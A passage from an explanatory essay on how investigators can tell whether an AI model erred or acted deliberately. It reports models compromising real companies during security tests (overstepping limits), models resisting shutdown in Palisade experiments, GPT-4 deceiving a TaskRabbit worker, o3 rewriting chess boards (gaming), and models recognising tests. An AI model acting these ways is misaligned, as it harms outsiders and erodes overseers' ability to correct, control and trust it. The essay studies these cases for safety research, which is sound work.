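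The Next Web drew the opposite conclusion in September, attributing the four incidents to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because all four involved the same partner's tests. The shared partner explains why four different models could reach the internet. But a model can attack real companies only if it can reach them, so incidents were bound to cluster in tests with internet access. The clustering is therefore weak evidence of how a well-behaved model would have acted in those tests.

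Ross McKerchar of Sophos had described OpenAI's breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and he saw the same lessons in Anthropic's (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). Sophos sells security products, which may incline it towards that view, but the claim that proper isolation would have prevented the harm is hard to dispute. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that both companies' models had kept to their assigned tests and not pursued goals of their own. This makes deliberate disobedience an unlikely explanation, but a model can still carry out its assigned task recklessly.

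Some analysts doubted the disclosures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether they were marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of more victims than OpenAI. AI companies can benefit from looking powerful, but the September assessment would make poor advertising because Anthropic admitted in it that its pre-release checks had missed the problem and that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5.

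### Two causes of one event

A common test of whether something caused an event is whether the event would have happened without it. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred without the open connection, so the misconfiguration was a cause. The model's conduct was also a cause, because a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real company would not have done the same damage. Similarly, the false route for YouTube spread worldwide only because Pakistan Telecom leaked it and PCCW did not filter it.

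Anthropic's later tests support the second half of the argument. It ran different models through a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. This difference suggests that the setup alone didn't determine the outcome. The rates aren't good estimates of behaviour in real use, because another AI system was trying to provoke the models, and the models could correctly conclude that they were in a simulation.

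The UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its cyber tests, and the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). So this kind of conduct doesn't require a misconfiguration. The setup still mattered, because the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

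Human decisions also contributed to Mythos 5's faulty conduct. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this training more usable, so Anthropic released it. Safety tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and a copy given more of this training averaged 2.8. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause, so the omission probably explains only part of the problem.

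Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to attack those companies, but "accident" is an incomplete description. People left a connection open and gave the models false information about it, and the models then ignored or misread evidence that they were harming strangers. The two faults need different fixes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that Anthropic has since introduced to halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. They would not help in a test like the British one, where the model was supposed to be online and had to recognise for itself when to stop.

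## Testing whether an AI system was mistaken or meant what it did

The right remedy for such an incident depends partly on what the model was trying to do. Routing investigators could assume that the people at Pakistan Telecom had intentions, but researchers disagree about whether language models do.

### What "intent" can mean for a model

An investigator can define a model's intent by its behaviour, without deciding whether the model has a mind. On this definition, a model intends an outcome if it keeps acting to bring about that outcome when circumstances change.

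Suppose an agent assigned to clear space on a company's server deletes the log of its own actions. An investigator reruns the job with the log in a different folder, then with a much smaller log, then with the first delete command blocked. If the agent deletes large files wherever it finds them but ignores the small log, it deleted the original log to clear space. If it deletes the log in every version, and tries a second command when the first fails, its behaviour is aimed at removing the log.

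An agent can also do harm by pursuing a legitimate task too single-mindedly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore grades incidents separately on how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how deceptive it was. Anthropic's four security-test incidents would probably score high for overreach and low for deception.

### The routing investigator's steps

An AI agent's actions are in one respect easier to reconstruct than a routing incident, because developers usually keep a transcript of every action. But transcripts can run to thousands of steps, and a faulty step may look normal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

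Base rates are also easier to measure, at least for a single model, because a tester can run the same exercise many times. For example, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of the 43 British runs that Anthropic reviewed. If those runs were independent, this suggests a true rate of between 11% and 35% for that model in that exercise. Rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and few of these can have given a model both a reason and an opportunity to break into anything.

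Asking whether a purposeful actor would have behaved this way can clear a model of malicious intent, much as CANTV's heavy prepending counted against interception. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept trying to quit its exercise, which a model intent on attacking outsiders is unlikely to have done. The question is less useful for showing that a model acted deliberately, or for clearing one that behaved clumsily. Models make mistakes that no competent person would make, so a clumsy action may still have been deliberate.

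Changed files and network logs are the simplest kinds of evidence that don't depend on the model's own explanation. Some researchers also use probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, describes how to check whether a probe detects an intention to deceive or only a false statement. In its tests, models said false things without trying to fool anyone, for example by being sarcastic or playing a game in which only wrong answers are allowed. If a probe also flags these statements, its results are poor evidence that a model intended to deceive.

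An investigator can often repeat an AI model's run with one condition changed, which is a great advantage over investigating a routing incident. Nobody can replay 24 February 2008 without the Pakistani regulator's order to see whether the false route for YouTube still appears. With a model, an investigator can remove or reword an instruction, or take away a permission, and count how often the behaviour recurs. Because a model's output varies by chance, the comparison needs many runs of both the changed and the unchanged version.

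*Why did my model do that?*, a post on what it calls model forensics, rates such changed runs as by far its most effective way to check a suspected motive. It also warns that the full effect of a change is hard to know. Deleting a threat from the instructions, for example, might also make the scenario look less like a test, so the post looks for agreement between several unrelated methods. In one of its cases, DeepSeek R1's deception turned out to come from a tendency to stay consistent with its own apparent past behaviour.

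### Finding the step that went wrong

When several agents work together, an investigator must first find out which one failed, and where. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could do this, using 184 failures collected from 127 multi-agent systems.

They called a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Where a run had several decisive mistakes, they blamed the earliest. Under this rule, the blame for the YouTube incident would fall on Pakistan Telecom's export of the route, not PCCW's acceptance of it. The rule is a convention for choosing one answer, not a judgement about who deserved more blame.

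Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures by reading the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Newer models still do not read logs reliably. *ReCast* (2026) tested three 2026 models, none of them the strongest available, by having them read each log one step at a time. They correctly identified the faulty step between about 11% and 32% of the time across Zhang and colleagues' data and a later collection, TraceElephant.

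Low scores may partly reflect bad labels. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object that a label records one person's opinion, so a different but equally good diagnosis is marked wrong. High scores can also mislead. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that on some existing tests, a program that always blamed the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time.

They instead test the diagnosis. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and recorded 62 runs that failed consistently. A second model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement action at one step. Five times, the software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It then does the same with the original action, as a placebo.

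```
causal repair = success rate with the new action
                − success rate with the original action repeated
```

If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the new action and one of five with the old action, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Without the placebo, the score would include recoveries that the agent sometimes makes on its own.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of 13 models, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model could repair. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures in finished runs but the weakest of five models at watching a run in progress and stepping in before an irreversible action.

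Canale and Soulis note that their score rewards any effective repair, even one that isn't at the original cause. A repair also can't show motive, because replacing a saboteur's action would rescue a run just as well as replacing a careless one. The agents in their study were making honest mistakes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a variant that comes closer to testing intent. It has the same model choose again at the same step, instead of inserting a better action, and measures how the outcomes change. If most new choices avoid the failure, the original was probably a chance error. If nearly all of them repeat it, the model has a stable tendency, though a stable misunderstanding would produce the same result. By November 2026, replay had enough support that *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposed including it in a reporting standard.

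### Models that appeared to resist shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. This began the best-known attempt to settle a question of motive by changing the conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later paper by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

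The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

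These results alarmed many people because self-preservation is an old worry in AI safety. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so a capable system might resist shutdown whatever its goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the simpler explanation that the model had two conflicting instructions and no way to tell which mattered more. The task required the model to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would prevent it from finishing. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

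| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to comply | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown overrides everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

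OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

The last row is the most informative. If the models had been protecting their own survival, finishing the maths should have made little difference. They resisted only when shutdown threatened the task, so by the behavioural definition they were trying to finish it. The fourth row supports this, since a threat of permanent replacement should have triggered any survival drive they had.

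Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a brief look around before complying, so its figures of 7% and 84% aren't directly comparable with Palisade's. Some apparent refusals were attempts to obey, in which Gemini issued no command because it took silence to be the way to accept the shutdown. The researchers corrected this misunderstanding in the same revision that made shutdown the top priority, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%.

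A perfect score over 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers allow for this and don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they argue that the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

"Ambiguity" overstates how unclear the instructions were in the second condition. Gemini was clearly told in advance to comply, yet it failed to do so at once in 16% of runs. The instructions didn't say what should happen to the unfinished maths, but most people would have understood them.

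Palisade's researchers found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. They agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and said they had never claimed a general will to survive. The two groups therefore disagree about the cause less than the publicity suggested.

The remaining dispute is about what a drive to complete tasks implies. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that instrumental convergence predicts exactly these results, because the model avoids shutdown in order to reach its goal, and explicit instructions suppress this only in the cases somebody thought to mention. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model keeps itself running because a particular task requires it, from a general kind, in which training has made it seek to preserve itself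 whatever the task. The experiments fit the narrow kind, and the researcher no longer counted them as evidence for the general kind.

Both are right about the data, since a narrow tendency that appeared in every long task would cause about as much trouble in practice as a general one. To tell how far the tendency extends, researchers would need to vary the tasks as thoroughly as they have varied the instructions.

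Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer a catastrophic risk from Palisade's study. No serious harm was at stake, the experiment used a single task, one model accounted for most of the problem, and clearer instructions removed it. The third reason holds only when the models are instructed to comply, because three of them resisted in most runs without that instruction.

### Apes and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes the fullest case against reading intent into a model's behaviour. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

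The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She seemed to have invented a phrase, but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that amounted to repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

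Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: striking anecdotes, missing controls, vague theory and language that assumes the models have minds. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad ones. It also reported that o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, a result that Summerfield and colleagues accept.

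They also suggest a control for the shutdown experiments, in which researchers could give a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model is as inconsistent about desserts as it is about shutdown, a menacing motive adds nothing to the explanation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* similarly warns, from experience, that conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the test.

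Palisade's researchers concede part of this criticism. They agree that showing a behaviour can occur doesn't explain it, and that it matters how long somebody searched for a prompt that would produce it. They say they found shutdown resistance on roughly their second attempt, which makes cherry-picking a less likely explanation.

Later evidence also answers some of the criticism. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests a year after the paper produced the nine out-of-bounds runs by Mythos 5. Those runs were counted, and the harm reached real people outside the test. The paper compares a model to an actor, whose villainy on stage tells us little about the person. That comparison is harder to apply when the harm is real, because an actor who robs a real bank in character has still committed a robbery. It remains useful for predicting what the model will do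 in a different role.

Summerfield and colleagues say the evidence was too weak for strong claims about scheming either way, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their paper therefore gives no more support for calling a model harmless than for calling it scheming.

### Where the comparison with routing fails

CANTV's earlier leaks were a good guide to its next one because its routers and filters probably stayed much the same from week to week. An AI developer, however, may replace a model within months, and the new one can behave very differently. For example, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise. The rate could also rise between versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults, but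 lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Unlike a router, a model might also change its behaviour because somebody is testing it. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite advance instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools for reading internal activity and found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

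Test awareness weakens the main advantage of repeated runs, so varying the tests matters more than repeating them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and that such a model would recognise nine out of ten kinds of test and behave well in them. If it recognises a test once, it will probably do so every time. A thousand clean runs of that test would then lower the probability from 20% to only about 18%. One clean run of each of ten different tests would lower it to about 8%, if the model's chances of recognising each were independent. Evidence from real use also helps, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

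The third difficulty is that a model's account of its own reasons, like the Replit agent's confession, may not describe what produced the behaviour. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the same range as the share of cases in which they failed to mention it.) The omission might be concealment, or the written reasoning might just be incomplete. For some models, outsiders can't read the full reasoning at all. When a critic of *Why did my model do that?* disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, its authors conceded that they had phrased their conclusion too strongly, partly because they couldn't see all of o3's reasoning.

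### Would present methods detect a higher risk?

The 2026 security incidents changed Anthropic's risk assessment. In August, the company raised its estimate of one category of risk posed by misbehaving models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples missing from the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

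The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments did not change their conclusions. A company with a veto would be more likely to suppress criticism than praise, so the critical parts deserve particular weight.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well only because training has taught it to do well on the tests.

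### Learning from the failures of weak systems

One response is to learn as much as possible while failures are still survivable. Weaker models leave readable transcripts, seldom hide their mistakes well and can do only limited damage. Anthropic's incidents exposed an open connection and a flaw in how the company had trained Mythos 5, and Anthropic could work on both before building a more powerful model. Routing history supports this approach, since operators learned to filter their customers' routes partly from accidents like AS7007.

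The opposing view is that these lessons may not carry over to stronger models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. A fix that works on a weak model may teach a stronger one only to avoid the behaviour where somebody is likely to look. Similarly, in routing, origin validation stops most typing errors, but the hijackers of Softaculous's addresses got past it by forging a path with the correct origin.

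Studying weak systems is probably a good way to learn about setups, permissions and monitoring, because an open connection is dangerous whichever model uses it. It is a much poorer way to show that a stronger model has no harmful goal.

### The cost of each mistake

Investigators who mistake a bug for malice may leave it unfixed. A developer who took Gemini's silence for defiance might have trained the model to suppress a survival instinct and never corrected the instructions. Such training can also make models less useful. Thorstad argues that some proposed solutions to the shutdown problem already reduce performance too much. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to believe a true one, and the collapse of ape-language research shows how completely a field can lose support.

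If investigators dismiss misaligned behaviour as a bug, they fix the setup and give the same model more access. If Anthropic had stopped at its first account, in which it mainly blamed the test software, it could have closed the open connection without addressing the model's recklessness.

The second mistake becomes more expensive as models gain ability and access. Suppose that releasing a misaligned model would do 50 times as much damage as delaying a sound one, which is again an invented figure. If *p* is the probability that the model is misaligned, delay is the better choice when:

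```
p × 50  >  (1 − p) × 1,   so   p > 1/51, or about 2%
```

This is far below the 99% that critics of the 2019 registry proposals wanted, because a developer can end an unnecessary delay as soon as further runs point to the instructions instead of the model.
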